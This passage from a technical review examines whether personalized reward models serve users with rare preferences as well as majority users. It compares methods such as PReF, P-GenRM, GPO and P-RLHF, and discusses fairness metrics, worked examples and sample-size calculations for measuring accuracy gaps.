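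| Choi and colleagues | UltraFeedback, four types | 10,000, plus 100 new, simulated | 16 | 55.7% | 61.6% | No, types equally common |

Personalizing too early can make a reward model less accurate. P-GenRM scored 7.4 points below the shared model with one comparison and 2.6 points below with two. It pulled ahead with three, and a fourth made no difference. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each number of comparisons, so these results partly reflect how well each version learned to use such short histories. To test new users, they gave the model three past interactions from people on a question-and-answer site and had it rank the outputs of six language models. Its average correlation with the reference ranking was 0.638, against 0.619 for the best general model. That gap is weak evidence of an advantage because, with six items to rank, it amounts to the smallest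 possible difference in one of the three topic areas.

PReF improved more gradually, scoring 77%, 83% and 85%. Shenfeld and colleagues call these figures win rates in one place and AUC in another. AUC measures ranking quality, with guessing scoring 50%, and neither measure is the same as accuracy. VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80% on the same measure, so PReF needed more than five comparisons to overtake it. A reward model trained on one user's comparisons alone needed over 500 to reach its full performance, which is consistent with the large amount of feedback that separate models need in the running example.

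In some other tests, extra comparisons hardly helped. On HelpSteer2, with more diverse users than in the table, PerSPL's accuracy rose only from 65.5% to 66.0% when the number of comparisons per user increased from 10 to 50. Meta Reward Modeling stayed at 64.7%, as PerSPL's reported lead over it implies. Choi and colleagues also found eight comparisons enough in practice, but Cai and colleagues found that every method improved steadily as new users supplied more.

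A flat accuracy curve can mean that a few comparisons were enough, or that the remaining error lies in the base rewards, which a new user's comparisons don't change. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which is true, and in the second case the model may still serve a minority user poorly.

The gains also depend on the baseline. PerSPL followed Cai and colleagues' protocol for the Reddit data, but its best shared model reached 64.6%, while theirs reached 67.8%. Against the higher figure, PerSPL's gain would be 2.3 points instead of 5.5. Little of the gain comes from pseudo-labels, which the model generates itself. They added at most 0.6 points for new users on HelpSteer2 and Reddit, compared with the same model trained only on real comparisons.

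Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, mostly young researchers in science and engineering. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred answers personalized by PReF to GPT-4o's ordinary answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). Some preferred the personalized answer almost every time, and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base rewards, learned from simulated users, may have missed what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

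### Why the counts may be too low for minority users

The simulated populations contain few rare tastes. PReF's 84 users each have a different pair of traits, such as wanting concise and formal answers, so each combination describes only 1.2% of users. But 12 of the 84 want concise answers, and the 12 who want verbose ones also help the model learn to measure length. An unusual mixture of common tastes is the easy case for shared features. In CoPL's tests, every type had 2,500 or 5,000 training users, compared with ten in the running example.

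P-GenRM's result with three comparisons can't carry over to a type as rare as the one in the example. Even if all three comparisons are disputed and the user picks the rare type's answer each time, the probability that the user belongs to that type is only 39%, so an ideal system would still rank disputed pairs the way the majority does. P-GenRM's five-point gain on Chatbot Arena must therefore come from more common differences between people, or from information other than the choices themselves. People on Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so three past conversations also show what someone asks about, and text can reveal a lot about taste. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no comparisons from the user, only one or a few samples of the user's writing.

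Borrowing from similar users works only if the system can find such users. When P-GenRM scored answers using eight similar users and ignored the user's own history, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the shared model on both. Combining eight similar users with 16 evaluations based on the user's own history gave the best results, 75.9% and 68.1%. Raising the number of similar users to 16 lowered these to 72.6% and 64.6%. The formula gives the similar users as a group the same weight as the user's own history, so if a user with rare preferences were matched only with majority users, half of the weight in every score would come from people with different preferences.

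CoPL has a related difficulty. If κ is 1 and every training user counts as a neighbour, its weights behave like the mixture model's probabilities, with each training user as a possible type. With 10 well-matched training users and 990 poorly matched ones, a new rare-type user needs about 33 random comparisons before the 10 carry as much total weight as the rest. A lower κ would favour the best matches after fewer comparisons, but would also make the result more sensitive to inconsistent choices.

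Simulated users are also more consistent than people. In PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2, a formula makes each choice. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes one source of inconsistency that real people have. Perfectly consistent users of a rare type would reveal their type after six random comparisons on average, while users who are 80% consistent would need 33 just to reach even odds. PerSPL's accuracy on PersonalLLM was above 95% with clean labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, it was 84.7%, or 81.5% without pseudo-labels.

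Pseudo-labels could make the reward model worse for a rare type of user. If a new user's weights still resemble the majority's, the model will confidently label answers by the majority's taste and then train on those labels as if they were the user's. *PerSPL* doesn't test whether this happens.

### Results for the worst-served users

Cai and colleagues report accuracy for the new users in PRISM whom each version of their model predicted worst.

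| Version | All new users | Worst 50% | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 53.2% | 43.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra influence for badly predicted users | 64.5% | 52.7% | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| Without meta-learning | 63.1% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 36.1% |

The learned starting point helped more than the extra influence did, and the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy stayed well below chance in every version. These users may not have rare preferences, though, because PRISM has only a couple of dozen comparisons per person, and about half of those are held out for testing. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and was tested on 11 comparisons, bad luck alone would give the lowest tenth an average accuracy of about 40%.

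High loss during training is an equally unreliable sign that a user is a rare type, because inconsistent choices also raise it. In the running example, the shared model's average loss is 0.64 both for a rare-type user and for a majority user who picks the favoured answer only 70% of the time. It is 0.50 for a typical majority user. Meta Reward Modeling would give the rare-type user and the inconsistent majority user the same extra influence.

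The influence is also limited. Cai and colleagues trained on two users at a time, and the two users' weights add up to about one. If the weights stay constant within each update, a type's share of the total would at most double, from 1% to 2%, even if it always received the full weight.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to breaking results down by how rare a user's type is. They grouped PRISM samples by the descriptions P-GenRM had written of the users, into clusters of between 18 and 930 samples. Giving every cluster equal weight barely changed P-GenRM's accuracy, from 65.3% to 65.2%, while a larger shared model's fell from 63.4% to 60.6%. This is the best sign in these tests that personalization helps smaller groups more. But the clusters depend on P-GenRM's own descriptions. If it describes a rare-type user as typical, that user's samples join a large cluster, where errors on them barely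 affect the average.

### Starting from the majority's preferences

A starting point learned from all users is close to the majority's preferences and far from those of rare-type users. Suppose the model already ranks undisputed pairs correctly, and a single weight w controls how it ranks the disputed ones. The model matches the majority at w = 1.39 and the rare type at w = −1.39. A new user makes 30 comparisons, five of them on disputed pairs. The outcome depends on where w starts and how strongly the method keeps it near that value.

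- **Neutral start.** The weight begins at zero, as in PReF. The model ranks disputed pairs according to whichever type's answer the user picked more often, and gets this right 94% of the time.
- **Known types.** The model knows both types and their prevalence, as an ideal mixture would. It switches to the rare type's ranking only if all five choices favour it, which happens for 33% of rare-type users.
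- **Average start.** The weight begins at the population average, 1.36, with a penalty on the squared distance from it. The penalty's strength matches how much the weight varies across the 1,000 users. Five comparisons can't then make the weight negative.

| Starting point | Accuracy, rare-type user | Accuracy, majority user | Average over 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
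| Known types | 73.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Average | 70.0% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

With the average start, a rare-type user would need about 60 disputed comparisons, or 360 in all, before the ranking of disputed pairs typically changed. With known types, the figure is 33. The average start is much slower because its penalty treats the population as a single cluster around 1.36, which makes a weight of −1.39 look almost impossible. Meta Reward Modeling has no such penalty, but stopping after one or a few small steps from a learned start can have a similar effect.

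The neutral start is by far the best for the rare type, but it is the worst on average because each of the 990 majority users loses 0.6 points. A developer tuning for average accuracy would reject it. Because of the same trade-off, a method that looks faster in a published few-shot curve could be slower for minority users.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A rare-type user who answered only disputed questions would need five or six comparisons to reach even odds, instead of 33, but the system would first have to know which questions are disputed.

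PReF chooses questions by how uncertain the model is about the user's weights. If the base rewards of two answers differ by a list of numbers d, its uncertainty about the pair is proportional to

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d_j d_jᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons the user has already made, p is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first answer in comparison j, I is the identity matrix, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose there are two base rewards and β is 0.02. For a pair that differs by one unit in a single base reward, √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d) starts at 7.1. After one comparison that varies only the first base reward, it falls to about 3.7 for that reward and stays at 7.1 for the second, so the next comparison should vary the second. PReF can also generate a pair of answers that differ in the desired way, so it doesn't have to find one in an existing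 dataset.

PReF needed 15 chosen comparisons to match the results of over 40 random ones, a 2.7-fold reduction. The same reduction would bring the 33 comparisons in the example down to about 12, which corresponds to asking a disputed question 45% of the time.

Disputed pairs are harder to find when few people dispute them. Counting votes doesn't reveal them, because the majority's favoured answer receives 79.4% of picks on disputed pairs and 80% on the others. A system that chooses the question with the highest expected information about the user's type would ask about a difference between common types before one that identifies a rare type. If a new user has a 1% chance of belonging to the rare type, a comparison that type disputes provides 0.008 nats on average. A comparison on which two equally common types disagree provides 0.193 nats, about 23 times as much.

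PReF's rule has an advantage here because it ignores how many people hold each preference. Once a base reward captures what the rare type wants, the rule selects questions about it as readily as questions about any other base reward of the same scale. But PReF initializes its base rewards from the strongest patterns in the training users' choices, and a pattern that comes from ten users in 1,000 may not be among them. If none of the base rewards distinguishes disputed pairs, the rule has no basis for favoring those pairs, and each further answer reduces the uncertainty about weights that can't describe the user. One in six random questions would still use a disputed pair, and developers could later use those answers to train the missing base reward.

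## Measuring reward accuracy for small groups

Researchers have to report accuracy separately for a small group to show how well a model serves it, because ten users in 1,000 barely affect the average. They must first decide who belongs to the minority, and the common rules for deciding this select largely different people. They also need enough test comparisons from the group, because a small sample can hide a real disadvantage or suggest one that doesn't exist.

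### Which users each rule selects

Dong and colleagues select users who match the majority vote less than half the time, and Zhao and colleagues, in one dataset, select the 15% with the lowest support rate. If user u makes n comparisons and the population has M users, that rate is

support(u) = (number of times another user agrees with one of u's choices) / (n × (M − 1)).

Suppose each of the 1,000 users in the running example makes 20 random comparisons. The table shows how many users these two rules would select on average, compared with selecting by nationality or by known type.

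| Rule | Rare-type users selected | Majority users selected |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority vote less than 50% of the time | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowest 15% by match with the majority vote | 5 | 145 |
| Has a nationality shared by 5% of users and unrelated to taste | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Has the rare type, where types are known | 10 | 0 |

The 50% rule selects almost nobody, and most of the people it selects are majority users who happened to answer inconsistently. The 15% rule selects about half of the ten rare-type users. With more comparisons it would select all ten, but it always selects 150 people, so the other 140 would still be majority users.

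Testing a model on the same comparisons used to select the users adds another error. On those comparisons, a shared model that ranks every pair the majority's way would be about 65% accurate for the 150 users in the lowest 15%. On new comparisons, it would be 79.7% accurate for them. Hardly any of these users have the large disadvantage that the first figure implies. The second figure is an average over all 150, so it doesn't show the ten-point disadvantage of the five rare-type users.

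Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this noise by calculating agreement from the simulated users' own scoring formulas. However, a low support rate doesn't mean that few people share a user's taste. The simulation gives nearly all of each user's weight to one of ten existing reward models, so about ten of the 100 simulated users share each taste. The 15 minority users are mostly those whose reward model disagrees most with the others.

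Selecting users by nationality can hide a rare taste even when nationality and taste are related. If one country had ten times the usual share of rare-type users, they would make up 10% of its users, and the shared model's accuracy for that country would be 79%, one point below its accuracy for majority users.

### What common datasets allow

PRISM records participants' demographic details alongside their choices, so researchers can compare accuracy between countries or age groups. It is less useful for finding rare preference types because participants write their own prompts. Different people therefore rarely judge the same pair of answers, and there is no majority vote to compare each person's choices with. Dong and colleagues also consider PRISM too small for modelling individual annotators effectively.

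*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) provides 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong language models. Ten existing reward models score every answer, and a simulated user's score is a weighted average of those ten scores. A researcher can therefore create a user type of any prevalence and know exactly which pairs of answers those users rank differently from the majority. The 1,000 test prompts yield 28 pairs each, or 28,000 test comparisons per simulated user, enough to make sampling error negligible.

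To check that these users differ, Zollo and colleagues simulated 1,000 of them and had each pick a favourite among the eight answers. One answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts. When they instead prompted a reward model with descriptions of 1,000 personas, one answer won a majority on nearly 90% of the prompts. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that the simulated users closely resemble real people, so a test on PersonalLLM can show whether a method can learn a rare preference but not how common such preferences are.

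| Dataset | Users | Possible definition of a minority | Main limit for studying rare types |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 real people | Demographic group | Few comparisons per person, on different prompts |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | Real annotators, of whom Dong and colleagues use five | Majority vote | Five people are too few to include a 1% type |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | Assigned preferences | Tastes are opposed, but none is rare |
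| PersonalLLM | Any number, simulated | Support rate or assigned weights | No real choices |
| DSP | 500 simulated by Zhao and colleagues | Assigned writing style, 5% of users each | Each type simply prefers one style |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 2,830, with one question each | None reported | One comparison per user |

Dong and colleagues also measure how much users disagree. They call a comparison controversial if any user disagrees with the others, and highly controversial if at least 30% of users oppose the majority. On TL;DR, 49% of comparisons are controversial and 27% are highly controversial. If all five annotators had judged every pair, shared the same tastes, and picked the favoured answer 87% of the time, 49% of comparisons would still be controversial, but only about 12% would be highly controversial. The remaining disagreement could reflect different tastes or pairs of nearly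 equal quality. A user type that makes up 1% of users could never make a comparison highly controversial by itself.

*Personalized RewardBench* pairs each user's question with two answers by a language model, one that meets the user's stated needs and one written to ignore them. Without information about the user, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72.4% of the time on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 percentage points.

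The benchmark reports results by topic but not by how rare a user's needs are. It has only one pair per user, so it can't measure accuracy for individual users, but a researcher could sort the 2,830 sets of needs by how common they are and compare accuracy across them. Human annotators also rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on five-point scales of factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so the pairs reflect differences in general quality as well as personal fit, which gives a shared model some help in identifying the preferred answer.

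### Accuracy gaps and inequality

Minority accuracy is the share of the minority's test comparisons that a model ranks correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest such share among several groups, and the accuracy gap is the majority's accuracy minus the minority's. All three depend on how the researcher divided users into groups.

Three other measures use each user's own accuracy, a_u. If there are M users with mean accuracy ā and standard deviation s, the coefficient of variation (CV) is

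CV = s / ā.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is

Gini = Σ_u Σ_v |a_u − a_v| / (2M²ā).

Both equal zero when every user has the same accuracy. Neither accounts for which users have low accuracy, so neither shows whether the cause is rare tastes, hard questions or inconsistent answers.

The third measure does include rarity. It is the slope of the straight line that best predicts a user's accuracy from their support rate, s_u:

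slope = Σ_u (s_u − s̄)(a_u − ā) / Σ_u (s_u − s̄)².

A positive slope means the model is more accurate for users with common preferences. Its size depends heavily on how the researcher defines support. If support means prevalence, it is 0.99 for the majority and 0.01 for the rare type in the running example, and the shared model's ten-point accuracy gap gives a slope of 0.10. If support means agreement with the answers a user favours, the values are 0.998 and 0.835, and the same gap gives a slope of 0.61. Zhao and colleagues define support as agreement for PersonalLLM and as prevalence for DSP, so their slopes for the two datasets aren't comparable.

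The next table shows these measures for the population of 1,000. It includes two methods that adapt to a user's 30 comparisons. One is given both types and their prevalence, and the other starts neutral on disputed pairs. The last row is a hypothetical model that is 70% accurate for everyone.

| Model | Majority accuracy | Rare-type accuracy | Gap, points | CV | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 80.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 | 0.0125 | 0.0012 |
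| Known types | 80.0% | 73.3% | 6.7 | 0.0083 | 0.0008 |
| Neutral start | 79.4% | 79.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally poor | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equally poor model helps nobody, but it scores as well as the neutral start and better than the shared model on every measure of equality. The CV and Gini coefficient are tiny even for the shared model, because the ten badly served users contribute little to a total across 1,000 users.

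In a real experiment, accuracy also became more equal but fell for the majority. Zhao and colleagues trained a personalized model, one of their baselines on DSP, with 10–30% more weight on minority users' comparisons. The CV was 0.137, compared with 0.151 for a similar model without the extra weight. The Gini coefficient was 0.076 rather than 0.082, and the slope was 0.17 rather than 0.24. Minority accuracy was three points higher, but majority accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.4%, and average accuracy also fell.

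### The gain for each group

Comparing each group's accuracy under two models avoids rewarding a model for making everyone equally badly off. For group g, the gain from personalization is

gain(g) = accuracy of the personalized model for g − accuracy of the shared model for g.

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) uses this measure for medical predictions. In one example, adding age group and sex to a model that screens 1,152 patients for sleep apnea lowered the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30, or about three more errors among the 123 older women and one or two more among the 49 young men. The model adjusted its predictions for age group and sex separately, which can cause errors when a particular combination of the two behaves differently.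 The paper reports that the effects also appear in test data, but the groups are small.

They also require that each group get better predictions by reporting its own personal information than by reporting another group's. The same check would work for a personalized reward model. A model that has learned a rare-type user's taste should predict that user's choices better from the user's own comparisons than from a majority user's. If VPL's latent variable has collapsed, swapping the comparisons should make almost no difference to the predictions.

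Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, summarize the gains by their minimum:

benefit of personalization = smallest gain(g) over all groups g.

A negative value means personalization harms at least one group. In a test on 24,720 people, adding sex, race and immigration status to a model of the UCI Adult dataset lowered the overall error rate by 0.2 points but raised it for six of the eight groups, by up to 2.8 points. The error rate fell by 0.4 points for the largest group, which made up 60% of the people, and this helped the overall result look favourable.

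Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't show when both models serve a group badly, because it only compares them with each other.

A Pareto improvement is a change that raises at least one group's performance and lowers no group's. Zhao and colleagues adopt this as their aim for reward models. In the table above, the neutral start is not a Pareto improvement, because majority users lose 0.6 points while the rare type gains 9.4. Strictly, the known-types model isn't one either. About three majority users in 10,000 would pick the rare type's answer on all five of their disputed comparisons, and the model would misjudge them. Majority users therefore lose 0.003 points on average, far too little for any realistic test to detect. A useful definition needs a tolerance, which the researcher should choose before seeing the results.

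### Accuracy on disputed comparisons

Overall accuracy combines comparisons on which everyone agrees with comparisons where personalization could help. The rare type disputes only one comparison in six, so the known-types model scores 73.3% overall despite getting only 40% of the disputed comparisons right, which is worse than guessing.

Disputed pairs are hard to identify in real data. Testing a personalized model only on the choices that a shared model got wrong does not isolate them, because those choices also include the user's own slips. The shared model gets 30% of a rare-type user's choices wrong. Of those 30 percentage points, 13 come from disputed pairs on which the user picked the answer their type favours, and the rest come from undisputed pairs on which the user picked the less favoured answer. A perfect personalized model would therefore score 44% on this test for rare-type users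 and 0% for majority users.

For a fair test, researchers have to choose the pairs without looking at the choices used for scoring. With PersonalLLM, they can pick pairs that two types' scoring formulas rank differently. With real people, they could train a separate model on some members of each group, find pairs where the models disagree, and test on other members' choices on those pairs. That still requires knowing who belongs to each group and having enough comparisons to train its model.

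### How many test comparisons are enough

If a reward model's true accuracy for a user is a and the test uses t comparisons, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/t). At 75% accuracy and 20 comparisons, that is 9.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94% is too wide to tell us much about any one user.

Pooling a group's comparisons helps. Suppose a researcher already knows that a model is 80% accurate for the majority and wants to detect that it is only 70% accurate for the rare type. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of comparisons needed from the rare type is

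n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1]² ≈ 137.

Ten users could supply the roughly 140 comparisons needed by giving 14 each. Cai and colleagues used 1,287 people from PRISM, of whom about 13 would belong to a type that makes up 1% of users. With about 11 held-out comparisons each, those 13 would supply about 143, which is barely enough even if the researcher could identify them.

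The calculation assumes that all rare-type users have the same true accuracy. If they differ, comparisons from one user are correlated, and each new one adds less information about the group. With t comparisons per user and a correlation of ρ, the total has to grow by a factor of

1 + (t − 1)ρ.

Suppose true accuracy varies among rare-type users with a standard deviation of ten points, which makes ρ about 0.05. With 20 comparisons per user, the total number of comparisons required rises from 137 to about 267, or 13 to 14 users. If only ten such users exist, each would have to supply about 41 comparisons instead of 14. If ρ exceeds 0.073, no number of comparisons from ten users is enough, and the researcher has to find more such users.

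Testing two models on the same comparisons measures the gain directly. In the running example, a perfect personalized model and the shared model rank only the disputed pairs differently. Detecting the ten-point gain would take about 130 random comparisons from rare-type users, or about 20 if all of them were disputed pairs. A model that ranks half of the disputed pairs the rare type's way would gain five points, and detecting that would take about 260 random comparisons.

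Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a minimum for a harder question, whether every group gains. They define a test's error as the average of two probabilities: wrongly finding a benefit and missing a real one. Random guessing has an error of 50%. To make an error of v possible with d equally large groups and a required gain of ε, each group needs at least

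m = ln(1 + 4d(1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

test examples. For two groups and an error of 25%, this is about 110 examples per group if the required gain is ten points, and about 11,000 if it is one point. The formula covers the worst case, in which exactly one of the two models is right on every example. When they mostly agree, as in the running example, fewer may be enough. But the formula gives only a minimum, and a dataset that meets it may still be too small.

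Testing one rare type of user chosen in advance is much easier than searching through many groups, which makes false alarms more likely. If 50 groups each supply 200 test comparisons and a model is exactly 80% accurate for all of them, the lowest measured accuracy will still average about 74%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that with 19 yes-or-no personal attributes, which define 524,288 groups, even a dataset with one example from every person on Earth would be too small to verify reliably that every group gains from personalization.

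Noise also makes users look unequal. If everyone's true accuracy were 80%, the true CV and Gini coefficient would be zero, but testing each person on 20 comparisons would produce a CV of about 0.112 and a Gini coefficient of about 0.06. The shared model in the running example would have almost the same measured CV, 0.113, so a disadvantage for ten users would be nearly impossible to notice from the CV.

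The same effect probably accounts for much of the inequality in the DSP results. If each user had 20 test comparisons, as in PersonalLLM, noise alone would produce a CV of about 0.12 for the ordinary personalized model and 0.13 for the one with extra minority weight, compared with the reported values of 0.151 and 0.137. Researchers can correct for this noise by subtracting the average of a_u(1 − a_u)/(t − 1) from the variance of users' measured accuracies, which leaves an estimate of how much their true accuracies vary.

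### Comparing demographic groups

Some studies of fairness in reward models don't measure accuracy at all. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, took 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight academic fields, such as physics and economics, and treated the fields as occupational groups. They asked eight reward models to score each abstract as an answer to a request to write one for that title. Since experts had written all the abstracts, they reasoned that a fair model should give every field the same average score. For each model they calculated

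normalized difference = (highest group average − lowest group average) / average over all groups.

For each of the eight models, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. The normalized difference was 10% for one model, 12% for another and between 40% and 263% in absolute value for the other six.

These figures don't measure how well the models predict anyone's preferences, because the test contains no comparisons. A model could give physicists and economists the same average score and still rank every pair of answers wrongly for economists. It could also give the fields very different averages and rank every pair correctly, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in score between answers to the same prompt. The normalized difference also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. If two groups average 2 and 1, it is 67%,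 but adding 10 to every score lowers it to 9% without changing any ranking. One model in the study had a value of −112%, which is possible only because its average score was negative. Differences between the fields' averages could still matter in a system that compares scores across prompts, such as one that discards all answers below a fixed score.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, work with real comparisons and come closer to measuring accuracy. Their method, FARO, trains a reward model on PRISM and penalizes differences between demographic groups. In its simplest version, the quantity it tries to equalize is

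q_i = average probability that the model gives to the choices people in group i actually made.

The fairness gap is the largest difference in q between any two groups. A second version measures the gap separately for comparisons the model ranks correctly and incorrectly, and a third measures it among people who share another attribute, such as age or education.

If the groups were the two types in the running example, q under the shared model would be 0.68 for the majority and 0.62 for the rare type, a six-point gap that reflects the ten-point gap in accuracy. But a model that gave every answer the same reward would also have no gap, since q would be 0.5 for everyone, so the gap should be reported with accuracy. FARO's training includes the ordinary prediction loss, which discourages giving every answer the same reward.

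FARO also guarantees a limit on the gap among people outside the training data. One term in this limit shrinks as √(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of examples from the smallest group and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. For a group with 200 comparisons and a 5% risk, this term is about 0.12, leaving out a constant. The limit would then be twice the shared model's gap.

The paper's main results concern demographic bias and harmful text. With one of the three language models tested, FARO reduced a measure of reliance on stereotypes from 14.7 to 6.8. The paper doesn't break down accuracy by how rare people's preferences are. If the ten rare-type users were spread evenly across demographic groups, every group would have the same q, and FARO's penalty would not push the model to serve those users better.

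## Whether personalization raises or lowers accuracy for minority users

In simulations, some personalized reward models predicted minority users' choices far better than a shared model did, while others did no better or did worse. Even the models that beat the shared one were usually less accurate for minority users than for everyone else. Most of this evidence comes from two studies that report results separately for minority users. Both simulated users whose minority tastes were much more common than the 1% type in the running example.

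### One minority user among eight

Dong and colleagues compared eight reward models on three datasets: TL;DR, with five real annotators, P-SOUPS, with six simulated users, and Personal-LLM, with eight. Two of the models ignored the user. One was an existing general-purpose reward model, and the other was a shared model trained on everyone's comparisons. The other six used information about the user:

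- **Separate models** train one reward model per user, on that user's comparisons alone.
- **A conditional model** adds the user's identifier to the prompt as text.
- **Retrieval** puts three of the user's past comparisons, on the most similar prompts, into a language model's prompt.
- **VPL** infers a latent variable from the user's comparisons.
- **P-RLHF**, the method of Li and colleagues, learns an embedding for each user.
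- **Group preference optimization (GPO)** trains a small network to predict a user's choices from that user's other choices.

In the basic version of P-RLHF, user i has the embedding

e_i = e_0 + o_i,

where e_0 is common to all users and o_i is a personal offset. The embedding goes in front of the prompt, and the language model processes it like extra words. Training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together to minimize

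loss = α × (loss using e_i) + (1 − α) × (loss using e_0).

The part of the loss that uses e_0 keeps the offsets from fitting a few comparisons too closely and makes e_0 a reasonable guess for a new user. It also makes every offset start from the preferences most users share.

GPO's network takes embeddings of a user's known comparisons together with a new pair of answers, and predicts which answer the user will choose. Training repeats this task across many users, so a new user's comparisons only need to be supplied as input. GPO stores no numbers for individual users.

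On Personal-LLM, user 8 is the one minority user by Dong and colleagues' definition, matching the majority vote on 33% of comparisons.

| Model | Accuracy, user 8 | Average accuracy, other seven users | Other users served worse than by the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no further training | 40% | 65% | 6 |
| Shared | 35% | 77% | – |
| Conditional | 36% | 79% | 4 |
| Retrieval | 60% | 47% | 6 |
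| VPL | 35% | 77% | 0 |
| GPO | 81% | 71% | 4 |
| P-RLHF | 57% | 88% | 0 |
| Separate | 71% | 82% | 2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that separate models preserve the minority user's preferences and that P-RLHF only partly preserves them. User 8, the minority user, disagrees with the majority so often that reversing all the shared model's rankings would give 65% accuracy. The separate model was six points more accurate than that, and P-RLHF was eight points less accurate. However, P-RLHF lowered nobody's accuracy, while separate models lowered it for two of the other users, by two and five points.

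GPO had the highest accuracy for user 8 but was right less than half the time for two other users. Retrieval's 60% is even less impressive because its average over all eight users was 49%, and a model that ranks pairs slightly against the majority tends to do well for someone who opposes the majority. VPL matched the shared model to two decimal places for every user, as it would if its latent variable had collapsed.

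These users supplied far more feedback than most people would. The average of the per-user results is close to what Dong and colleagues report for 10,000 training comparisons. If that total covers all eight users, user 8 supplied about 1,250. User 8 also made up an eighth of the population, so this user's preferences were much harder to ignore in training than those of ten users in 1,000 would be.

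The other two datasets show how the amount of feedback affects the choice between separate and joint training.

| Dataset | Training comparisons | Shared | Separate | P-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 1,000 | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Personal-LLM | 100,000 | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | 1,000 | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS | 10,000 | 50% | 79% | 83% |
| TL;DR | 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| TL;DR | 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |

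On P-SOUPS, where users have opposed preferences, P-RLHF was 19 points behind separate models with 1,000 comparisons and four points ahead with 10,000. A jointly trained model has to learn to distinguish users before it can benefit from what they share. On TL;DR, whose annotators all matched the majority vote at least 81% of the time, separate models never beat the shared model by more than a point. Training a separate model therefore helps users with unusual preferences, but it can reduce accuracy for users with common ones because it discards relevant feedback from other people.

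Dong and colleagues also tested new users on Personal-LLM, giving the models 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each.

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, unchanged | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, trained further on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

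GPO almost reached the 85% accuracy of separate models trained on the full dataset. Training the shared model further on the new user's comparisons made it slightly worse. Copying the most similar existing user hardly helped, and it should help least for someone with rare preferences, who may have no close match among the eight existing users. These accuracies are averages over new users, so we can't tell from them whether GPO's 30 comparisons would be enough for someone like user 8.

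### Twenty comparisons per user

In the PAFO study, Zhao and colleagues gave the models much less feedback, with 20 training and 20 test comparisons per user. On Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15 of 100 simulated users with the lowest support rates, and on DSP it is the 75 of 500 who prefer one of three rare writing styles.

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
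|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with regularization | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On Personal-LLM, VPL lowered minority accuracy by 6 points and GPO lowered it by 23. GPO was slightly more accurate for the majority than the shared model, so it seems to have learned the common preferences well and applied them to nearly everyone. On DSP, neither method differed much from the shared model.

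The DSP figures are so low because almost every comparison in DSP involves the disputed preference. One answer is in the user's favourite style, and the other is in one of the remaining four styles, chosen at random. A shared model that ranked the five styles by popularity would place both common styles above all three rare ones, so it would be right for minority users on 25% of pairs, not far from the 31.5% in the table.

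The pairs are also easier to judge than most real ones. In Personal-LLM, each pair contains the user's favourite and least favourite of eight answers, and the simulated users' preferences are always consistent.

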